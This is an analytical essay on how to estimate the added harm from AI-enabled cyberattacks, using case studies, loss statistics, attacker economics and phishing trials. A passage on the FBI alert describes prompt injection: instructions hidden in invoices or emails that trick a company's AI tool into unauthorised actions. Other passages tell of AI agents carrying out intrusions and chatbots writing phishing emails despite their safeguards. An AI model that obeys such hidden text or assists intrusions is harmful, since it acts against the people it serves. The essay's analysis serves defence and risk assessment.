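# How much to fear AI-enabled cyberattacks: telling added risk from ordinary cyber risk

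## What would a well-judged fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks look like?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into other people's computers without permission, to steal from them, spy on them or stop the computers from working. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI system does some of the work, from drafting a deceptive email to carrying out most of the break-in. Criminals and governments did heavy damage with cyberattacks long before AI could help them, and they would continue without it. A warning about AI-enabled attacks is therefore informative only to the extent that it covers what AI adds.

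### One hacker and a hundred companies

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI to attack more than 1,200 websites, and it broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher at the security company NorForge who watched it happen, told Reuters, "It's a new world now." The AI cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per break-in, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

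Nobody seriously doubts that AI was used in this attack, but it is unclear how much harm the attack did. A hundred break-ins of this sort could do great damage or very little. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site was a standalone one that held only product support information. Most of the other victims did not reply.

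It is also unclear what would have happened to those companies without AI. Criminals have long broken into online shops in bulk. Sansec, which sells security software to online shops, counted 4,275 stores that seven criminal groups broke into in under four months of 2024 (*Thousands of Adobe Commerce stores hacked in competing CosmicSting campaigns*, 2024). The groups planted code on the checkout pages to copy customers' card details, and Sansec made no mention of AI. But all seven groups used one known flaw in one family of shop software, which a simple script can exploit over and over, whereas the AI of 2026 typically worked at a site for about 23 hours before it got in. Skilled people can do that too, but hardly for $50 a time. So AI was probably needed for mass break-ins that took this much work at each site at this price, though plainly not for mass break-ins at shops in general.

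*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) presented the same case as part of a trend, and published reports have risen steeply. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of attacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use, has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289. The compilers warn that the tally includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. Even a perfect count would not measure added harm, because it would rise sharply if every criminal switched to AI tools and stole exactly as much as before.

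The number of organizations an attack reaches is also easy to confuse with the number it harms. In another case from the same autumn, hackers compromised ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used an AI hacking tool named ARTEX. Microsoft, as quoted in Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), said the group used the tool to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants (each one customer's own area within a cloud service) at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Sign-in attempts can fail, yet the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the compromise gave access to those 2,250 tenants, and TechSpot's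 *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) counts thousands of ConnectWise customers among the victims. The version of the FBI alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days after the alert's date, mentions only "attempted sign-ins".

Microsoft wrote that most of the group's targeting failed, though the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). The group has been active since 2021, before capable AI agents existed, and would very likely have been attacking somebody in the autumn of 2026 even without ARTEX. The tool may have changed how many organisations the group could attack, and how fast.

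### How an intrusion proceeds

Both campaigns followed a sequence of steps much older than AI. An attacker first finds a target, usually by scanning the internet for systems that respond and working out what software they run. They then get in through a flaw in that software, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a trick. The first machine is rarely the valuable one, so they move through the network, picking up more passwords and permissions until they can reach the databases, the mailboxes or the controls. Then they steal the data, or scramble it so that the victim cannot work. A criminal, unlike a spy, still has to collect the money, for example by demanding a ransom or selling card numbers.

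An attack can fail at any of these points. The FBI found ARTEX intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It also recorded attempts to move on to the servers that control a network's accounts, but security software on the victim's machines blocked those attempts.

To get in, an attacker can use a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. An *exploit* is the code or procedure for using that flaw. A *patch* is a fix that the software's maker publishes and each organisation then has to install. The *patch window* is the time between when attackers can first use a vulnerability and when a given organisation installs the patch. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no patch when attackers first use it or researchers find it.

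In the 2024 break-ins at online stores, the software's maker had already released a patch when automated scanning for the stores' secret keys began. Three quarters of the stores had not installed it by then, according to Sansec. The patch also did not cancel keys that thieves already held, so some stores that installed it were still exposed.

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, which carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A chatbot can tell a hacker what to try next, while an agent tries it, reads the error message and tries something else, for hours if necessary. ARTEX works this way. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the tool passes the job to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or various Chinese developers and runs the commands they return. Its developer published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which organisations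 commission hacking of their own systems to find weak spots.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public list of attackers' known tactics and techniques called MITRE ATT&CK (the MITRE catalogue), which gives security staff a shared vocabulary. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given point, such as getting in. A technique is one way of doing it, and each has a number, so two companies with the same intruder can recognise the same habits. The FBI matched ARTEX's behaviour to existing entries in the catalogue at stage after stage. That is decent evidence that the tool was doing familiar things quickly, but it is weaker than it looks because the entries are broad. One of them covers exploiting any application that faces the public internet, so an ingenious new trick would fall under the same entry as a ten-year-old one. The catalogue also doesn't take speed into account.

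### Four factors

Getting from cases like these to the size of a risk takes some arithmetic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from four quantities, which for present purposes come down to this:

**expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success**

"Expected" here means the statistical average over all the ways the year might go. An actual year can fall far above or below that average.

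For the hacker with the $5,000 bill, three of the four factors are roughly known: one attacker, some 1,200 attempts in about three weeks, and a success rate of around one in twelve. The loss per success is unknown, so the product could be almost anything. The cost of $50 per break-in, the figure people remember, is not in the formula, but it matters indirectly because cheap attempts encourage more attempts and more attackers.

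An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If AI made a stage that used to stop half the attacks that reached it stop none, the overall chance would only double, as long as the other stages held as well as before.

*Baseline risk* is the cyber harm we would expect if attackers had no useful help from AI. *Uplift* is how much attackers' use of AI changes expected harm from that baseline. It is most simply expressed as a ratio, the four-factor product with AI divided by the same product without it. Every number in the following example is invented.

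| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 | × 1 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 60 | × 3 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | × 1.2 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $45,000 | × 0.9 |
| Expected yearly harm | $5 million | $16.2 million | × 3.24 |

In the example, attempts per attacker triple because agents do not get tired, the success rate rises by a fifth, and the average loss falls by a tenth because attackers who try more targets reach smaller victims. Expected harm rises to 3.24 times its earlier level, although no attack in the table is of a new kind and the typical victim loses less than before. An investigator who examined these break-ins one at a time would find nothing unusual. The example also holds the number of attackers constant, which is a conservative assumption. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex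 operations, and if that doubled the number of attackers, expected harm would be 6.48 times its earlier level.

Judging the added risk requires the baseline as well as the multiplier. A tenfold increase in a type of crime that costs $10 million a year adds $90 million, while a 10% increase in one that costs $10 billion adds $1 billion. Baselines for cybercrime are rough, and errors compound when estimates are multiplied. If the estimate for each of the four factors could be double or half its true value, the product could be sixteen times too high or too low.

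A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe a 2026 in which attackers had no AI. Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline from historical rates and past cases, then ask experts how far AI of a given ability would shift each factor. This method is reasonable and probably the best available, but last year's losses are an imperfect guide to this year's baseline because companies put more of their business online, defences change, gangs come and go, and some of last year's attackers already had AI. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI has made things comes from unstated assumptions about what would have happened without it.

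### More of the same, or a new route

The table shows *scale-driven risk*, which is added harm from known kinds of attack becoming cheaper, faster or more numerous. A *new class of risk* is harm through a route that did not exist, or could not be used in practice, before AI.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes both an increase in the scale of familiar attacks and a new kind of attack. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI models and agents of the sort already on the market, a label that makes the threat easy to overestimate.) In the familiar kind, attackers exploit several minor configuration mistakes in rapid succession until they have administrative control. The new kind targets companies whose own AI tools read incoming emails, invoices or customer tickets. An attacker can hide instructions in such a document and trick the tool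 into doing something nobody authorised. This was not possible before companies had tools that act on what they read. A person can write the hidden instructions by hand, so a search for attackers who use AI could miss this kind of attack.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The old defences still work against scale-driven risk if people apply them everywhere and sooner. TechSpot reported that observers blamed the South Korean bank breaches linked to ARTEX largely on weak security, including the lack of a second login check beyond the password. Attackers got into the security company Barracuda with a credential for an outside service that Barracuda had stopped using and never revoked. Existing defences could have closed both gaps. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to respond, so the FBI recommends that systems cut off compromised accounts automatically and that staff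 review the decision afterwards.

None of that does much about the hidden instruction in the invoice. The tool has a valid login, may be fully patched, and is acting on text as it was built to do, so spending more on faster patching would do little to reduce this risk. The FBI recommends designing systems that read untrusted material so that they can't make payments or alter records until a human approves.

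The ratio is also undefined for new classes of attack, because their baseline is zero. One has to estimate the added harm directly in money, without historical data.

The border between the two is not sharp. Murray and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could overwhelm defences that used to be sufficient simply by attacking faster and more broadly. A defence that withstands a thousand attempts may fail against ten million, and the added volume then opens a route that nobody could use before. A workable test is whether the old defence, properly applied, would still have stopped the attack. If it would, the risk is scale-driven, even if the attack was alarmingly fast.

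### Fear that is too high, and fear that is too low

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. If half of them happen, the forecaster was complacent, and if none of a hundred do, the forecaster was alarmist. Only claims definite enough to be wrong can be scored this way. "AI will unleash devastating attacks" is too vague, but a forecaster can be scored on many claims like "There is a 10% chance that a single AI-run attack costs more than $1 billion next year."

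Good measurements would help, but they are scarce. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in cyberattacks or for tracking how that changes, which limits how well policymakers can match their response to the danger. The report forecasts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and may favour defenders later, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

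With so little to go on, people can fear AI-enabled attacks too much or too little. They fear them too much when they read attempted sign-ins to 2,250 tenants as 2,250 thefts, or treat a rising count of AI-enabled attacks as a rise in attacks overall. The opposite mistake gets less attention, perhaps because it sounds sensible. People make it when they are reassured that most of the attempts failed, that the techniques were all in the catalogue already, and that the typical victim lost less than victims used to. All three are true of the invented example above, in which expected harm more than tripled.

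## How much harm do cyberattacks already do?

The worked example started from an invented baseline of $5 million a year. A real baseline is harder to establish because published totals for the United States range from about $16 billion to almost $200 billion a year, and most of that is fraud, in which the criminal may never break into a computer.

### What victims tell the FBI

In 2025, victims of online crime filed 1,008,597 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), reporting losses of $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). About 85% of the losses came from what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud, such as fake investments and bogus technical support. The FBI groups five other types of crime as "cyber threats": data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a thief takes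 over someone's phone number. Together these accounted for $518 million in losses, or 2.5% of the total.

Fraud and break-ins overlap. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. Some of these criminals first break into a real mailbox while others only imitate an address, and the FBI's totals do not separate them. Counting all of these cases and every "personal data breach" as break-ins would raise the break-in share of reported losses to 23%. So break-ins account for very roughly a fortieth to a quarter of reported losses, and anyone who warns that AI hackers will multiply a $20.9 billion problem is using too large a figure.

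In 2025 the FBI also began to publish figures for complaints marked as AI-related. There were 22,364 of these, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of about $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. Break-ins accounted for hardly any of the AI-related losses, although the FBI's breakdown by type leaves some unassigned.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
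|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| The five "cyber threat" types | $518 million | $6 million | 1.2% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The AI label can be wrong in both directions. It applies to any complaint that mentions AI, so a man who lost his savings on a fake "AI trading platform" could qualify even if the swindler used no AI. Victims also often can't tell when an attacker did use AI. A company hit by ransomware sees locked files and a demand for money, not the tools the gang used to get in. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, and the losses in those 16 add up to zero.

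The FBI thinks the label misses many cases in which AI was used, because many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Its evidence is that AI-related investment losses were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI may well be right, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most swindlers weren't using AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699, but most of that difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, where the average loss is about $118,000, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Even labeling every AI-related complaint correctly, like counting every AI-enabled attack, wouldn't measure how much harm AI added.

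### How break-ins begin and what ransomware costs

Verizon, the American telecoms company, has the broadest collection of cases of break-ins at organisations, pooled from the records of almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which an unauthorised person obtained data. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so they give a fair picture of breaches just before the hacking agents of 2026, though attackers were already using AI for parts of their work.

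Excluding breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. That figure includes breaches with and without AI, although the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) might suggest otherwise. Phishing, or deceptive email, started 16% of breaches, and stolen credentials such as passwords started 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone live, for example by calling the IT help desk and posing as a locked-out employee.

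Stolen credentials had been the most common way in, at 22%, but part of their fall comes from Verizon's decision to count pretexting as a separate category. Without that change, the credentials figure would have been 16%. Stolen credentials also appeared at some point in 39% of breaches, so they remain at least as useful to attackers as their rank as a first step implies.

Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches. Of the victims, 69% did not pay, and the median payment among those who did was $139,875, down from $150,000. In an appendix to the report, risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that the 48% describes only organisations whose defences had failed, that noticed the breach, and whose case reached one of Verizon's contributors. Because it leaves out companies that fought off their attackers, it does not measure a company's chance of being hit.

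Verizon also concedes that ransomware may be overrepresented in its data, because gangs publish lists of their victims, which makes cases easy to find. Gangs also lie about their victims. When Verizon matched the lists against payments to the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets, the median gang had collected from only about 9% of the victims it named. Some of those victims were probably invented, and some real ones paid so quickly that they were never listed.

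Sophos (2026), a security company's survey of organisations hit by ransomware, suggests that about 27% of them paid, close to Verizon's 31%. It found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks and that 48% of the organisations whose data was encrypted paid. The 27% assumes that nobody else did. Estimates of the sums paid differ more. Coveware's *Mass Data Exfiltration Campaigns Lose Their Edge in Q4 2025* gives a median payment of $325,000, more than twice Verizon's, perhaps because Coveware responds to ransomware incidents and larger companies are more likely to hire such a firm. Coveware's median had also more than doubled in a single quarter, so any one figure is only a rough guide.

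These figures suggest that the FBI's ransomware total of $32 million, less than $9,000 per complaint, is far too low. If 31% of the FBI's 3,611 complainants had paid the median ransom Verizon reports, the payments alone would have come to about $157 million. The FBI calls its own figure "artificially low" because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and because some victims report no amount.

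Those omissions matter because the ransom is often the smaller part of the damage. In April 2025 an attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer disrupted online sales, stock ordering and refrigerator monitoring for weeks. Verizon cites an estimated loss of £300 million, more than ten times the total losses that ransomware victims reported to the FBI that year. The harm from ransomware could therefore rise even as ransom payments fall.

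### Losses with a heavy tail

Losses from cybercrime have a *heavy tail*, which means that a few extreme events make up much of the total. Wealth also has a heavy tail, but height does not, since one very tall person barely changes the average height of a thousand people.

Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, measure the concentration with a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal quantities. In that model the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction P of people is

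**top share = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))**

where α describes how quickly large values thin out. The closer α comes to 2, the more unequal the distribution. For American household wealth, α is about 2.32, and the richest 1% hold about a third of everything. In an early set of FBI complaints, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median only $575. A gap that wide corresponds to an α of roughly 2.06, at which the top 1% of victims bear 78% of the losses. The exact percentage depends on the Pareto curve being a good fit, but a mean nearly ten times the median indicates a very lopsided distribution on any model.

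Those complaints came largely from individuals. Organisations can lose far more, especially in the largest attacks. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software that looked like ransomware, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine, crippling the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, among others. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, which is more than 70,000 times the median ransom payment reported by Verizon.

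In 2025 an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by severity, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion, spread over some 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That one theft was nearly three times the total losses that complainants reported under the five "cyber threat" types in the whole year.

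The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved no attacker, so its losses don't count as harm from cyberattacks, but they show how large a *correlated loss* can be. A correlated loss strikes many organisations at once because they share software, suppliers or defences. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Parametrix, a firm that models such outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest American companies alone. NotPetya was a correlated loss that somebody caused on purpose. Shared dependence is also common. In Verizon's data, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, up 60% from the year before.

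Averages are misleading when a few losses are far larger than the rest. The FBI's average loss is $20,699, but few losses are close to that. Phishing complaints average about $1,100 and investment fraud complaints about $118,000. An organisation that budgets for the average attack will set aside too much in most years and far too little in a year with a severe attack.

A quiet year is also poor evidence of safety. Suppose a $10 billion attack has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. It adds $1 billion to expected yearly harm, but nine years out of ten will pass without one. If AI doubles the chance to 20%, the probability of a quiet year only falls from 90% to 80%, so a quiet year is almost as likely with the added danger as without it. Even five quiet years in a row would have a 59% probability if the yearly chance were 10%, and 33% if it were 20%. A single disastrous year would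 be somewhat better evidence, since it is twice as likely if the risk has doubled, but one attack like NotPetya wouldn't prove a trend.

### Why the totals disagree

Complaint totals leave out victims who never complain. Surveys avoid that problem by asking a sample of people and scaling up their answers, but the scaling goes badly wrong when a few people lose far more than everyone else. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if one respondent out of 1,000 reports a $50,000 loss, that answer alone adds $10 billion to the national estimate, because each respondent stands for about 200,000 people. In a 2006 survey of identity theft for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, analysts discarded two of about 5,000 answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate.

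Exaggerations and understatements in surveys of losses can't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero, while there is no limit to what a person may misremember or invent. The rarity of victims makes this worse. If half of all victims answer a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, victims will be overrepresented fivefold relative to everyone else. And if more people invent losses than suffer them, a bigger sample doesn't help.

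Surveys of rare, concentrated losses will also often produce estimates that are too low, even when everyone answers truthfully, because the sample can miss the few people with the largest losses. Wealth surveys have the same problem. The richest one in 10,000 households hold a tenth of all wealth, and a sample of 1,000 has only a one in ten chance of including any of them. If one person in a survey of losses answers falsely, the estimate can instead be far too high.

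A third method multiplies reported losses to account for those that go unreported. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, which is the FBI's figure for reported losses, $20.877 billion, multiplied by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had told the police (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

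Under-reporting on that scale is plausible, but the 14% is a share of victims, and the federation applies it to dollars. If 14 of 100 victims lost $10,000 each and told the authorities, while the other 86 lost $1,000 each and didn't, reported losses would be $140,000 and true losses $226,000, so the right multiplier would be about 1.6. If people are more likely to report large losses than small ones, the federation's multiplier of 7.1 is too high, perhaps by a lot.

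There are signs that they are. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which ran the survey, reports an average loss of $1,090; *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) describes the survey in full. The average FBI complainant of 2025 lost nineteen times as much. Crime changed in the eight years between the two figures, but the two groups hardly look like samples of the same people. The survey also covered only seven types of fraud against individuals, whereas the federation's multiplier inflates companies' losses too, turning $3 billion of business email compromise into $21.6 billion.

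The Consumer Federation of America considers 7.1 conservative because some studies find that only 4% or 5% of victims report, which would imply a multiplier of 20 or more. But a lower reporting rate doesn't justify using a multiplier based on the number of victims to estimate dollar losses. The federation also mistakenly states in its press release that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The total already included those losses, which Consumer Federation of America (2026) calculated by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1.

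The FTC publishes how much its fraud estimates depend on assumptions. Older Americans reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the agency for 2024, and the agency estimates that the true figure was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion (ConsumerAffairs, *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*). For Americans of all ages, the upper estimate was $195.9 billion (PYMNTS, *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*).

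Even totals of reported losses differ between agencies. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC for 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). That is about $5 billion less than the FBI's total. The agencies' figures for investment fraud are close, at $7.9 billion in the FTC's testimony to Congress and $8.6 billion in the FBI's report. Much of the remaining gap may come from business email compromise, which mostly hurts companies.

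### Growth that began before capable AI

Despite their faults, the FBI's figures have the great advantage of going back 25 years. An undercount can still show a trend if people's willingness to report doesn't change much.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
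| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the two fastest years of growth came before criminals had a capable chatbot, let alone an agent. Complaints had been rising for even longer. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that they went from 288,000 in 2015 to over a million in 2025, with a jump during the pandemic. Since 2020, however, complaints have increased by only about a quarter while losses have grown fivefold, so the growth in losses now comes mainly from larger losses per complaint. The FTC has found a similar pattern in its own data. Lois Greisman, an FTC official, told Congress that the rise came largely from people who lost $100,000 or more (PYMNTS).

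Any estimate of how much AI added to the 2025 total depends on what losses would have been without it. If they had stayed at their 2022 level, AI could have added $10.6 billion. If they had kept growing as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have reached nearly $40 billion in 2025, which would mean that AI prevented almost $19 billion in losses. Neither assumption is sensible, but anyone who measures AI's effect by comparing this year with last year is assuming that losses would otherwise have stayed flat.

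The record for break-ins is thinner, and the trend is less clear. Data breaches account for most of the losses among the five "cyber threat" types, and victims reported $534 million from them in 2023, $365 million in 2024 and $435 million in 2025. Ransomware complaints rose by 28% over the same period. Because losses are heavy-tailed, one large victim's decision whether to file a complaint can move the breach figure by $100 million. Only a very large AI effect on break-ins would stand out from this variation, and a moderate one could go undetected in the yearly totals for years.

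## Which parts of an attack does AI make cheaper?

We can also look for AI's effect on break-ins by examining criminals' costs. Most cybercriminals want money, and they can't keep up attacks that cost more than they bring in. If AI makes an attack cheaper, it becomes profitable to use against more people and companies.

### When an attack pays

An attempt pays, on average, when the chance of success times the expected gain is greater than the cost. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft paper from the early 2010s, stresses that the cost has to include finding the victim and turning access into money. It helps to write that last cost separately:

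**break-even takings = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success + cost of collecting**

Takings are what the criminal gets from one successful attack. The cost of collecting covers everything between getting access and having money to spend. Dividing by the chance of success accounts for failures, since a criminal who succeeds once in 100 attempts has to pay for all 100.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster spends half an hour researching a person and writing them a convincing email. At $20 an hour, each attempt costs $10. If one attempt in 100 works, each success costs $1,000, plus another $200 for collecting the money, so the fraudster needs to take at least $1,200 from each victim to break even. If AI does the research and writing for 10 cents, with the same chance of success, each success costs $10 plus the $200 for collecting. The fraudster can then profit from attacking people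 who would lose between $210 and $1,200.

In this example, the cost of an attempt fell a hundredfold, but the break-even point fell less than sixfold because collecting still cost as much as before. Even if attempts were free, the fraudster would need to take $200 to break even.

This rule applies only to crime for money, because spies and saboteurs don't have to make a profit. But their budgets and staff are limited, so cheaper attempts let them attack more targets.

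### Why most people escape most attacks

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, even though much security advice assumes that attackers try everything until something works, so that a single weak point is fatal. They argue that someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on average across all of them, and a trick that works on a few may not be good enough. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

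There are also too few attackers to target everyone. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote, so even two million cybercriminals would each have had a thousand people to attack.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley separates attacks that take barely more effort as the number of targets grows, such as mass phishing, from attacks that take fresh effort for each target. Mass attacks reach nearly everybody, but a message that millions of people receive is easy to notice and block. Attacks that take individual effort work better on each target, but Herley argues that only a tiny fraction of users will ever see one, however clever it is. People with bad passwords have owed much of their safety to attackers' unwillingness to spend hours on each of them.

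An AI agent can do the afternoon's work instead. Its cost still grows with the number of targets, but each may cost so little that this hardly matters. At a hypothetical five cents per dog's name, a million names would cost $50,000. Whether the attack is profitable depends on how many accounts the names open and how much of the stolen money the thief keeps.

### Finding the right victims

Sending email was nearly free long before AI. Herley explains in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that fraudsters still don't want as many replies as they can get, because each reply starts a correspondence that wastes their time if the person backs out without paying. A ridiculous story about West African riches puts off sceptics at the start, so the few people who do answer are more likely to pay.

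The rarer good prospects are, the better the fraudster has to be at telling them from everyone else. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a good prospect and the fraudster needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. By the formula in Herley's paper on scale, the fraudster needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among good prospects as among other people (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). By comparison, in figures Herley cites, a mammogram flags women who have breast cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who don't, even though medicine has had decades to improve the test.

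If a chatbot handles the correspondence and makes labour so cheap that one success in 1,000 attempts is profitable, the sign has to be only ten times as common among good prospects as among other people. A sign as reliable as a mammogram would meet that standard. AI may also supply better signs by reading what people publish about themselves.

If Herley's explanation is right, scams should also become more believable when conversation takes less work. A fraudster who has time to chat with sceptics has less need for a story that drives them away, and can try to win some of them over.

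### What the phishing trials measured

Researchers can test the early stages of a scam fairly easily by sending people harmless bait and counting who clicks. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues split 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails with no personal content, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails personalised by human experts, and also 54% for emails from an AI tool that looked up each person online and wrote the email without human help. When a person checked the AI's work, 56% clicked. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the people it looked up.

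Phishing emails personalised by AI succeeded 54% of the time, the same rate as those personalised by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. This suggests that a criminal who already writes to each victim individually would succeed about as often with AI, but at lower cost. The 4.5-fold increase is relevant to criminals who send everybody the same email, because AI makes personalising affordable for them.

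The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. Heiding and colleagues also calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. That figure depends on assumptions about how many people who click a link go on to enter a password and lose money, which the trial did not measure.

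Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to spot phishing, ran much larger comparisons on its customers' staff. In 2023, 4.2% of recipients fell for emails written by human experts and 2.9% for emails written by ChatGPT, so the AI did 31% worse. AI was still 10% worse than the experts in November 2024 but 24% better by March 2025. Hoxhunt profits when people worry about phishing, but it also reported the earlier results, which gave them less reason to worry about AI. The trend is probably real, but the gain is small in absolute terms. If experts were still fooling about 4% of recipients, a 24% improvement would mean about one extra victim per hundred emails.

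Later in 2025 Heiding worked with Reuters on a trial in which about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in emails written by commercial chatbots. The trial was good evidence that chatbots would write usable phishing emails despite their safeguards. It included no emails written by human fraudsters for comparison, so it couldn't show how much AI added. The 11% is also far below the 54% from the previous year's trial, and the two trials used different people and emails, so neither number is a general success rate for AI phishing.

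All of these trials used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models may well write more convincing emails, but they can't double a click rate that is already 54%. The cost of each email can keep falling, so lower costs are likely to matter more than better writing, at least for personalised phishing.

Better phishing also affects only the attacks that begin with phishing, which made up 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. If AI doubled the number of successful phishing attacks and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 16%.

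### Getting in and getting paid

AI also reduces the effort needed for much of the technical work. An intruder has to search for weak points, write code tailored to the victim's systems and understand unfamiliar software, often in a foreign language. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese-speaking hacker's agents did this in attacks on shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

Access to a bank account is hard to turn into money, because banks can reverse most transfers once somebody notices the fraud. Herley explains that thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits how much thieves can steal, which may be why stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny per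 dollar.

Other kinds of access were worth even less. Herley cites estimates that a network of hijacked computers sending a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, and that criminals could buy access to a thousand infected machines for $100 to $180.

These prices are old, and one part of the argument is out of date. Herley mentions ransomware only briefly, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. It has since become one of the main ways to make money from a break-in. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which banks can't reverse, and gangs steal data before locking it, so they can threaten to publish it even if the victim has backups. These changes made collecting money much easier without AI, and AI or something else could make it easier still.

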